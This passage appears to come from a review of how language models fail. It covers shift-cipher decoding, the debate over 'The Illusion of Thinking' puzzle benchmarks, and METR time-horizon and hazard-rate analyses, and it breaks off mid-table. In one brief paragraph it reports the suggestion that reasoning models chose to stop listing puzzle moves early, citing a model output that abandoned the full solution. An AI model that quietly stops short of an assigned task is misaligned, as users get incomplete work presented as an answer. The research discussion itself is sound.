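
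The regression can't distinguish this explanation from memorisation, because its frequency term would absorb any advantage of shift 13, whatever the cause. McCoy and colleagues' 2024 tests of o1, which compared shift 13 with shift 12, have the same problem. Their results on sorting and acronyms don't, because neither task has a shift at which direction stops mattering.

Better evidence for memorisation comes from tests without written steps. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode whole sentences without writing out any steps. It scored 82% at shift 1, 76% at shift 3 and at least 50% at shift 13, but below 3% at every other shift, including 2% at shift 2. Direction confusion can't explain why shifts 1 and 3 are easy and shift 2 is not. Distance can't either, since shift 25, like shift 1, takes a single move, and GPT-4 almost always failed at it. The three shifts it could handle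 are the three most common in web text.

Among those three, GPT-4 did better at shifts 1 and 3 than at 13, even though 13 had the highest count. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents from the collection they searched. GPT-4o was later also more accurate at a famous shift. When Musawi and Lu told it to output only the answer, it got 64% of real-word texts right at shift 3, 11% at shift 6 and 4% at shift 9, averaged over encoding and decoding.

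GPT-4 therefore had some ability specific to a few famous shifts. These tests don't show whether it used that ability when it also wrote out the letters.

### Wrong letters followed by right answers

Prabhakar and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's written letters and its final answer were correct, separately for shifts 4 and 13. They reported the results for their most probable words and for their least probable strings, with 100 of each. "Letters right" means that all seven were right:

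| Words and shift | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words, shift 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Common words, shift 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Rare strings, shift 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Rare strings, shift 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

The first column of counts holds only 19 of GPT-4's 53 correct answers for common words at shift 4, and 15 of the 70 at shift 13. It would hold all of them if GPT-4 had simply joined up the letters it wrote. The second column counts the answers GPT-4 got wrong after writing the right letters, which happened with 8 common words and 23 rare strings across the two shifts. In the last column, where both the letters and the answer were wrong, rare strings again did much worse, with 78 failures at shift 4 and 65 at shift 13, against 40 and 29 for common words.

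The third column bears most directly on memorisation. After writing at least one wrong letter, GPT-4 still gave the right answer for 34 common words at shift 4 and 55 at shift 13. It could have corrected many of these by knowing how words are spelled, as a reader would turn "shrinez" into "shrines", but that wouldn't help with a rare string such as "xcbrouw". Only 1 of the 79 rare strings with wrong letters ended in a right answer at shift 4, compared with 19 of 84 at shift 13. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so at shift 13 GPT-4 must have had some other source of information about the correct letters.

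Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at shift 13 GPT-4 could reach the answer either through the written letters or directly from the encoded text. The direct path would depend on memorisation, and GPT-4 could fall back on it when the letters were wrong. GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen these nonsense strings before, so it must have memorised how the cipher changes letters or fragments of words.

Memorisation is a more plausible explanation for the third column than direction confusion. Direction confusion could explain it if GPT-4 silently decodes the word again as it writes the answer, since this second attempt would also be safe from direction errors at shift 13. But for direction errors alone to make success 18 times less likely at shift 4, GPT-4 would have to go the wrong way on about a third of the letters. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single success at shift 4. Shift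 4 also takes fewer moves than shift 13, which should have made it easier.

Direction confusion could still account for part of the spike at shift 13. It affects the individual letters, and GPT-4 wrote all seven correctly less often at shift 13 (16 times for common words and 16 for rare strings) than at shift 4 (26 and 21). The gain at shift 13 over shift 4 therefore arose in the step from the letters to the final answer. But shift 13 takes nine more moves than shift 4, which may have hidden a benefit in the letters. A fair comparison would use shifts 12 and 14, but the study does not report these counts for them.

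### A conflict between the text and the counts

In three of the four groups, GPT-4's overall accuracy was higher than it would have been if the model had joined up its letters: 53 against 26 for common words at shift 4, 70 against 16 for common words at shift 13, and 26 against 16 for rare strings at shift 13. It was lower only for rare strings at shift 4, at 8 against 21. These counts conflict with the study's text, where Prabhakar and colleagues write that overall accuracy was generally lower.

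The counts cover two of the 25 shifts and two of the five probability bins, so the statement may hold for the other shifts and words. Alternatively, the study's table may have its labels for letters and answers the wrong way round. Swapping them would bring three of the four groups into line with the statement. It would also remove the evidence for a second path, because the 19 rare strings at shift 13 would become cases in which GPT-4 wrote the right letters and then gave a wrong answer. However, the swap would contradict the study's text, which discusses the counts as labelled, and its summary, which gives 70% and 26% as the final accuracies at shift 13.

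Prabhakar and colleagues also report in a poster that the individual steps are usually correct. This can be true of single letters even though most chains contain a mistake. If errors are independent, 16 to 26 perfect chains in 100 would mean that 77% to 82% of letters are right.

### Where the preference for likely words acts

A preference for likely words could affect each letter as GPT-4 writes it, or only the final answer. The counts suggest that it mainly affects the final answer. GPT-4 wrote all the letters correctly about as often for rare strings as for common words (21 against 26 at shift 4, and 16 against 16 at shift 13). The gap in correct final answers was much larger, about 45 points at each shift.

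A smaller effect on the letters is still possible, because samples of 100 could easily miss a difference of ten points. The letters GPT-4 has already written are part of its input, and after s, h, r, i, n and e, another s is a natural continuation. This would help with the later letters of common words but not with the first.

Rare strings might also be harder to assemble, even for a model with no preference for likely words. Musawi and Lu found that joining letters can be difficult in itself. They asked GPT-4o to write a full table of letter substitutions and then the converted text. Every valid table was correct, but GPT-4o converted only 10% of real-word texts correctly at shift 6 and 2% at shift 9, again averaged over encoding and decoding. Writing such a table is easy once the first entry is right, because each later entry moves one place along the alphabet, but using it requires looking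 up letters out of order.

The wrong answers would help to distinguish these explanations. A model that prefers likely words should turn nonsense into real words, while one that has trouble assembling the letters should produce nonsense with letters missing or out of place. The test in which GPT-4 wrote asterisks instead of letters gives some evidence of a preference for likely words. With no letters to work from, GPT-4 often produced words related to codes and computing, such as "encryption", "Javascript" and "Instagram".

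Common words might also have an advantage because GPT-4 had seen them in encoded form. McCoy and colleagues note that a model is more likely to have seen the encoded version of "time" than of "emit". If this were the main cause, the advantage of common words over rare strings should be largest at the popular shift 13. It was no larger there than at shift 4, so familiarity with encoded words probably explains little of it.

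The term "probabilistic reasoning" can suggest more about the process than these results support. McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict that a model would be biased toward likely answers, but they explicitly do not claim that the model calculates the quantities in the rule. Their prediction concerns the function the model computes and does not specify how the model computes it.

### Measurements that would separate the processes

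Some of these questions need no new experiment. According to the study's code page, Prabhakar and colleagues stored all the models' outputs, so anyone could calculate the accuracy of single letters at shifts 12, 13 and 14. In the worked example of direction confusion, they are 80%, 88% and 80%. A memorised table for shift 13 could produce the same peak, so the types of error matter too. At shift 12, going the wrong way gives the letter that belongs to shift 14, while miscounting by two places gives the letter for shift 10 or 14 about equally often. Any excess of 14s over 10s therefore estimates how often the model confused the directions. If counting that excess as correct raises accuracy at shift 12 to the level of shift 13, there is no sign of memorisation in the single-letter results.

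A different alphabet would provide a cleaner test. Hou and colleagues gave models alphabets of 4, 9 and 13 letters as well as the full 26. In a 20-letter alphabet, shifting by 10 gives the same result in either direction. An advantage at shift 10 would come from this symmetry, since no one uses that cipher on internet forums.

The stored outputs could also help distinguish counting from a single subtraction. If the model counts, error rates should be similar for all letters at a given shift, whereas if it subtracts once, errors should cluster on letters that cross the end of the alphabet. Interventions would test the process more directly. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, but Meta has released those of Llama 3.1 405B, which showed similar trends in the cipher study. Researchers could move Llama's activations from a cipher problem into a subtraction problem, as Feucht and colleagues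 did with months and addition. If the model then output the decoded letter's position, that would support a single subtraction. If the model counted, probes should find the intermediate letters one after another in successive layers. If it used a letter table, researchers might be able to disable one pair of letters without affecting neighbouring pairs.

To find where the preference for likely words acts, researchers could write the seven letters themselves and have the model give only the answer. If they wrote "shrinez" and the model answered "shrines", the preference must have acted on the answer, because the model did not choose the letters.

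## Puzzles of growing size: what a sudden fall in accuracy shows

Decoding one letter of a shift cipher never takes more than 13 moves, but in some puzzles researchers can make the shortest solution as long as they like without changing the rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four such puzzles. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles reached a certain size, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked general reasoning ability. Critics responded within days, and the researchers replied in a later version of the paper.

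### The puzzles and the results

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks means moving the top n − 1 out of the way, moving the largest, and then moving the n − 1 onto it. The number of moves M(n) is therefore 2M(n − 1) + 1, or 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

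The other three puzzles grow more slowly:

- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one gap between the colours and have to swap sides. They can slide forward or jump over one checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
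- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern. The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long reasoning, and compared DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same network. They also measured the accuracy of o3-mini. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times without tools. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but the solution did not have to be the shortest.

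On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, both scored zero. The reasoning models' chains of thought grew longer with puzzle size, then became shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although most had plenty of tokens left. This was clearest in o3-mini.

The researchers also checked the solutions Claude wrote while reasoning. On small puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it found correct solutions late. With eight or more disks, it found almost none.

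In another test, the prompt included pseudocode for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Following a method should take less computation than finding one, yet accuracy collapsed at about the same sizes. Claude's first illegal move also came at unexpected points. In the Tower of Hanoi, it sometimes made more than 100 legal moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, it went wrong at around the fourth. The researchers suggested that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

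Shojaee and colleagues inferred from these results that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". They took the shrinking chains of thought as a sign of an inherent limit on how the models scale their reasoning, and the pseudocode results as a sign that the models are poor at following logical steps. They acknowledged that the puzzles cover a narrow part of reasoning and that they could not examine the closed models' internal workings.

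In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Gary Marcus used the study to argue that models like Claude and o3 were very unlikely to lead to general intelligence. He also discussed a weakness in the argument: many people make mistakes with eight disks too. Few would conclude from this that those people have no method.

### Four explanations of a cliff

At least four processes could produce a sudden fall to zero. They predict different lists of moves, and different changes to the test should remove the fall:

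| Explanation | Expected list of moves | What should remove the cliff |
|---|---|---|
| No general procedure | Goes wrong where familiar examples run out | Supplying the procedure |
| Correct procedure, carried out unreliably | Goes wrong well before any limit, often in different places on different attempts | Checking or repeating each step |
| Limit of the test format | Correct until space runs out, or wrong whatever the model does because the puzzle has no solution | More space, tools or a solvable puzzle |
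| Decision not to continue | Correct, then stops early | Asking for a few moves at a time |

Asking the model for a program instead of a list of moves helps distinguish the first explanation from the others. A model with no general procedure should not be able to write a program that works for any number of disks, unless it has memorised one.

The suddenness of the fall is weak evidence for any of the four. If each move has a fixed chance of error, compounding alone produces something like a cliff in the Tower of Hanoi, because every extra disk doubles the number of moves:

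| Disks | Moves | Accuracy with 1% error per move | Accuracy with 0.1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | below 0.01% | 2% |

Plotted against the number of moves, the same accuracies form a smooth curve with no threshold.

### Running out of space, or stopping early

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution with 12 or perhaps 13 disks. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) estimated 8 tokens per move and put the maximum at 13 disks. They wrote that this matched the failures in the study.

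Running out of output space doesn't explain most of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and Lawsen estimated that the moves for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens. The first illegal move also came early, at around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so moves with ten. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the study, where space could matter.

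In a revised version, Lawsen accepted that most of the failures came well before the limit and proposed that the models had chosen to stop. The evidence was an output posted on social media, in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Khan and colleagues similarly compared the shorter chains of thought to a person's sensible decision to give up on an unmanageable task, but did not test this.

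In their replies, the researchers do not separately address the possibility that a model chooses to stop early. A correct list that ends early contains no illegal moves, so stopping early can't explain an illegal move at move 40, though it could explain some failures on larger puzzles. A model might also stop working out each move and write the rest of the list from a rough sense of the pattern, which would produce both shorter chains of thought and early mistakes. Testing this would require making the model write out the state of the puzzle after every move.

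In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the answers caused the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model had ten attempts at each size and still failed consistently from about eight disks upward. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks. Their moves were mostly legal, but they went back and forth without reaching the goal.

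This result makes it unlikely that output limits or a reluctance to write long lists were the main causes of the fall in accuracy. But it doesn't show that the difficulty lay in the structure of the puzzle, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded. All 255 moves still had to lead to the goal, and small errors accumulate over many short answers just as they do in one long answer.

### Puzzles with no solution

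The original River Crossing tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Lawsen pointed out that these puzzles have no solution, so every model was bound to score zero. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them but replied that their main finding still held because most models had already failed at three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles. It reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. The solution is long but repetitive, with two pairs crossing and one pair bringing the boat back until everyone is across. The model had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the size that the Apple team used for three pairs, so not every reasoning model of the time failed as early as those in the original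 study.

The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles. A simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while a solver who doesn't know a rule for River Crossing has to search. Shojaee and colleagues objected that there are far fewer possible 11-move sequences than 255-move sequences, but a solver who knows the Tower of Hanoi rule doesn't have to search through the possible sequences.

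### The ban on tools

Khan and colleagues argued that the study measured an "agentic gap", meaning that the models could reason but lacked the means to act on their reasoning. They based this on a few chat sessions about River Crossing. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed at five pairs with a boat for three, and sometimes said that a solvable puzzle was impossible. When it could run Python code, it solved 20 pairs with a boat for four, after its first plan failed in simulation and it switched methods. GPT-4o, an ordinary model with the same tools, gave an invalid solution to that puzzle.

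Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to study how models reason, and that using a tool well doesn't require understanding. They compared their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it. Banning tools is reasonable for measuring how reliably a model carries out steps. But it can't show that a model has no general method, and a model that writes a working search program has one in some form.

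Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, but doesn't give the number of trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models could have recalled it. Asking for programs that solve puzzles with changed rules would better test whether the models can work out a procedure.

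### Small errors over many moves

Khan and colleagues also objected that the study had not compared its results with the accuracy that compounding errors would produce. They calculated that a model that gets 99.99% of moves right would solve the 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time, but they did not measure any model's error rate.

In reply, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and it failed completely at eight disks. With random sampling, its accuracy had been 18.2% at eight disks and zero at nine, so random token choice did not cause the collapse. The result doesn't rule out compounding errors, because models also make mistakes at temperature zero, as GPT-4 did with ciphers.

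Where the first illegal move occurs is better evidence against a constant error rate. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. If "almost" means 95%, its error rate was about 0.17% per move. At that rate, it would solve 66% of eight-disk puzzles, and its first error in the others would come at around move 120 on average. In the study, the first illegal move came at around move 40 to 50. The model may have gone wrong even earlier, since the simulator did not count legal but unhelpful moves as errors. So the chance of error per move must have been higher in the larger puzzle.

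*A Model of Errors in Transformers*, by Raju and Netrapalli (2026), offers a reason. They suggest that small inaccuracies build up in the network's attention to earlier tokens, and that the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. In the simplest case of their formula, accuracy over c steps is

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the noise. If r is 1/10,000, accuracy is 98% over 50 steps, 63% over 100 and 22% over 200. A constant error rate that also gives 63% over 100 steps would give 80% over 50 and 40% over 200. Accumulating noise therefore keeps accuracy high for longer and then makes it fall more steeply, without any change of method.

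Raju and Netrapalli tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, asking for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They numbered the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not work. They also gave the models a rule that uses the move number in binary to pick the disk. Move 12 is 1100, for example, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and it followed their formula, while a constant error rate fitted the data poorly.

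This is strong evidence that a collapse can occur when the model doesn't have to work out a solution. The evidence about attention's role is weaker, because the researchers inferred that role from the shape of the curves, and a version of the formula in which noise grows more slowly fitted about as well. The formula also did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all until the prompt made the model follow one fixed method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. Switching methods could also explain why Claude sometimes got further with ten disks than with twelve, and would support the Apple team's narrower claim that models reason inconsistently across puzzle sizes.

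### Correcting each step

If unreliable execution causes the collapse, correcting errors at each step should prevent it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their system used a separate model call for each move and repeated the call until one answer led all the others by a set number of votes. Relatively small models without long reasoning were good enough.

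If a model gets a step right with probability p and all its errors are the same wrong answer, the correct answer wins by k votes with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the system would finish a million steps about a third of the time. With a lead of four, it would finish about 99% of the time.

Splitting the task up is not enough without error correction. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the task into stages and still saw failures at eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model make one move at a time and see the resulting position, but this did not delay the collapse either. As the puzzles grew, the model's choices became less like both the best moves and random moves, which suggests it settled into a wrong pattern. The experiments used different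 models and prompts, so voting may not explain the whole difference in results.

Meyerson and colleagues' system also did part of the work outside the model, by dividing the task into steps and passing the position from one call to the next. Their result shows that the single steps are easy for a model, but not that a model can keep track of the whole procedure by itself.

### Results from 2026

The newest models with published results on these puzzles get further before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro succeeded in about 80% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in over 70%. Both handled River Crossing well, while the other models frequently failed from the second level on. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the fourth level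 of the Tower of Hanoi without a collapse in accuracy. No model solved the hardest Checker Jumping puzzles. There seem to be no published results for the strongest models of late 2026.

Utsho and colleagues drew much the same conclusion as the Apple team, that models rely on brittle heuristics. They assumed that accuracy would decline gradually if a model was truly reasoning step by step, and collapse abruptly if it was matching patterns. But their paper also gives the compounding formula and notes that it produces a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. They also counted an answer as a "collapse" when the model gave no complete, readable solution within its token budget. In those cases the model may have reasoned badly, but it may also have run out of space or stopped early.

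If models fail because they make occasional errors in carrying out the steps, the sudden fall in accuracy should come at larger puzzle sizes as models improve, though the other explanations allow this too. The number of disks a model can handle in the Tower of Hanoi also understates much of the improvement. If the chance of error is the same on every move, cutting it to a tenth lets a model complete ten times as many moves, but this adds only about three disks because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed.

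In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), of EPFL and Apple, studied which steps models get wrong. Their prompts included a rule that picks a good move from any Checker Jumping position. The earlier Apple team's pseudocode for this puzzle only told the model to try moves and backtrack, so the model still had to do most of the search. That test is therefore weaker evidence about whether models can follow a known solution.

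Pushkin and Abbé gave each step to a separate model call and recorded whether the model chose a wrong move or chose the right move but wrote down the wrong new position. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were mostly wrong moves, spread thinly across the solution. On Checker Jumping, most of its errors came from copying the board incorrectly after choosing the right move, often by leaving out one checker from a long row of the same colour. These errors clustered on a few steps, where the model was wrong more than half the time. Different models had trouble with different steps, so the puzzle did not make those steps hard. Voting over repeated calls can't correct such errors, because the wrong answer usually wins.

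With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 20% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, 100% with 14, none with 15, 96% with 16 and none with 17. A test that stopped at 15 would have shown a complete collapse, but the model solved nearly every puzzle with 16. When Pushkin and Abbé had it predict several moves ahead and combined predictions from neighbouring positions, it solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 and 80% with 17, which takes 323 moves. For this puzzle, the zeros came from a few copying errors, not from a limit on the size at which the model could apply the rule.

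## Long tasks: inferring how agents fail from success rates

Researchers can count the moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi, but they can't do the same for most of the work people give to agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and search the web over many steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, therefore measures task length by how long a skilled person takes to do the task. Researchers have drawn several conflicting accounts of how agents fail from METR's curves of success rate against task length.

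### METR's time-horizon curve

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It normally runs an agent six times on each task, then fits a curve to the results:

S(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

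Here S(t), a log-logistic curve, is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is one half, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 33% of the time on tasks twice as long as its horizon.

Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so the horizon does not measure how long an agent works. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described model capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

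### A constant failure rate

The hazard rate is the rate at which an agent fails at a given point in a task, if it has not already failed. For METR's tasks, it is measured in failures per hour of human working time. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the probability of completing a task of length t is S(t) = e^(−λt), which is the compounding formula with continuous time in place of separate steps. The success rate then halves each time task length increases by ln 2 ÷ λ. This length is the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay.

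Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the log-logistic one, with one adjustable number instead of two. If the failure rate is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

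Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that a long task may consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, with agents rarely recovering from an earlier mistake. This would also explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

People did not fit this pattern. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would have completed only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord gives 6.25% instead of 0.4%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, rather than with each additional hour and a half.) Ord suggested that this might be because people are better at correcting mistakes, but also because the data pooled people of different ability. He acknowledged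 in a footnote that pooling easy and hard tasks could distort the agents' curves in the same way.

### A falling failure rate

Ord changed position in February 2026 because of a new fit to METR's data. The fit used a Weibull curve, S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale and κ the shape. The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, falls with length if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Ord reported in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. It was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. Each time the length doubles, the hazard rate falls by about 24% if κ is 0.6 and about 35% if κ is 0.37.

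Ord concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", whereas a half-life implies a constant hazard rate. An agent that gets through the start of a task becomes less likely to fail in each later hour, perhaps because it has understood the problem or fixed its early mistakes.

Ord also reported that METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve. The Weibull curve's 99% horizon was one twentieth as long, but the data were not enough to determine which curve was right for very short tasks, where agents rarely fail.

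### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

A falling rate in the pooled data doesn't require a falling rate in any task. Suppose an agent fails at a constant 0.1 per hour on half of its tasks and at a constant 1 per hour on the other half. Its overall success rate is

S(t) = ½e^(−0.1t) + ½e^(−t)

| Task length | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Success overall | Pooled hazard rate per hour |
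|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 3 hours | 74% | 5% | 40% | 0.16 |
| 6 hours | 55% | 0.2% | 28% | 0.10 |

The pooled rate starts at 0.55, the average of the two. By three hours, the agent fails almost all the harder tasks, and 94% of its successes come from the easier ones. Making the tasks slightly longer then reduces its successes at little more than the easier tasks' rate of 0.1. Someone who saw only the overall column would conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

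METR's tasks do differ in how likely a model is to solve them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third in every run and another third in none. If it had an even chance on every task, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of them.

### Which processes fit the curve

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out exactly what a time-horizon curve can reveal about the failure rate within a task. In Zhao's model, an agent completes a task of length t with probability

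p = e^(−Z(t/s)^k)

Z is a task's difficulty, which varies between tasks but has the same distribution at every task length. In the example above, Z is 0.1 or 1. The number k describes the shape of the hazard rate within each task. The rate falls when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. The number k differs from κ, which describes the shape of the curve after pooling all the tasks.

Zhao proved that a log-logistic curve with steepness β is compatible with a within-task shape k if and only if k ≥ β. For a Weibull curve, the condition is k ≥ κ. The curve therefore sets a minimum for k but no maximum. For example, a fitted κ of 0.6 is compatible with a failure rate that falls within each task (k = 0.7), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). The larger k is, the more the tasks must differ in difficulty to produce the same curve.

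So a log-logistic or Weibull curve can't show that the failure rate falls within tasks, however precisely the curve is measured. Zhao illustrated this by simulating tasks that each had a constant failure rate but differed in difficulty. A Weibull fit to the pooled results gave κ = 0.53, lower than the value of about 0.6 that had persuaded Ord.

The half-life reading has the same problem. When β is below 1, constant, rising and falling failure rates all fit the curve. Only a rising rate fits when β is above 1. At the boundary, β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly at this boundary, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

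### Running the same task twice

Running each task twice helps here, as it did with the noisy reasoner and the memoriser, because it shows how much the tasks differ. In the example, the agent completes 39.5% of three-hour tasks. If all the tasks were alike, both runs of a task would succeed 16% of the time (0.395 squared). With two groups of tasks, one easier than the other, both runs succeed 28% of the time, because the agent tends to complete the easier tasks both times.

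Zhao showed how to get from this agreement to the shape of the hazard rate. If m₂(t) is the probability that two runs both succeed, then

m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

Succeeding at a task twice means surviving its total hazard twice. If the hazard rate is constant, one task twice as long has the same total hazard as the two runs, so the agent's success rate on six-hour tasks is also 28%. If the rate rises during a task, the total doubles before the task is twice as long, and if the rate falls, it doubles later. Researchers can therefore find the task length at which one run succeeds as often as two runs both succeed at length t, and compare it with 2t.

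For a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8, three different processes give the same success rate for single runs but different rates for pairs. At the 50% horizon, the formula gives:

| Hazard rate within each task | k | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 50% | 43% |

This method requires the runs of a task to be independent. If a server fault makes two runs fail together, the tasks will seem to differ more than they do, and the estimate will move towards a rising rate.

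### Whether a long task starts like a short one

Even with repeated runs, the estimate describes what happens within a task only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be as a separate task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR's data can't confirm it, because each task has only one length and is scored only on whether the agent finished.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of two-hour tasks. It might get through the first hour of either kind of task 80% of the time, then fail half the time in the second hour of the longer ones, so the hazard rate would rise during the task. Or the first hour of a two-hour task might already be harder, perhaps because there is more code to read. The agent might then get through each hour about 63% of the time, which also gives 40% overall, but with a constant hazard rate within the task.

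Zhao proved that this ambiguity is general. Whenever an agent's chance of finishing falls as a task gets longer, some set of failure rates satisfies the assumption and gives the same final results. No statistical method that uses only those results can distinguish these rates from the agent's actual ones. A few patterns contradict the assumption, such as a higher success rate on longer tasks, but harder opening steps usually don't produce such a pattern.

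To test the assumption, researchers need to record whether the agent is still correct at a fixed point in short and long tasks that begin the same way. The most direct test uses a short and a long version of the same problem. If length doesn't affect the shared steps, each version should be equally likely to have the higher accuracy at that point on any given problem.

### Zhao's four experiments

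Zhao ran this test on chains of simple arithmetic. The prompt gave a starting number and two lists, a and b, and the model had to calculate each value from the previous one as xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ. A 24-step chain was identical to the first half of a 48-step chain. Each of the four experiments used 100 new chains, with eight runs at each length. Three experiments tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the fourth tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, both small open reasoning models.

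In every experiment, the models did worse on the shared steps when those steps belonged to a longer task:

| Experiment | Steps in the short and long task | Drop in runs with all shared steps right (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| 2, Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| 2, Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
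| 3, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
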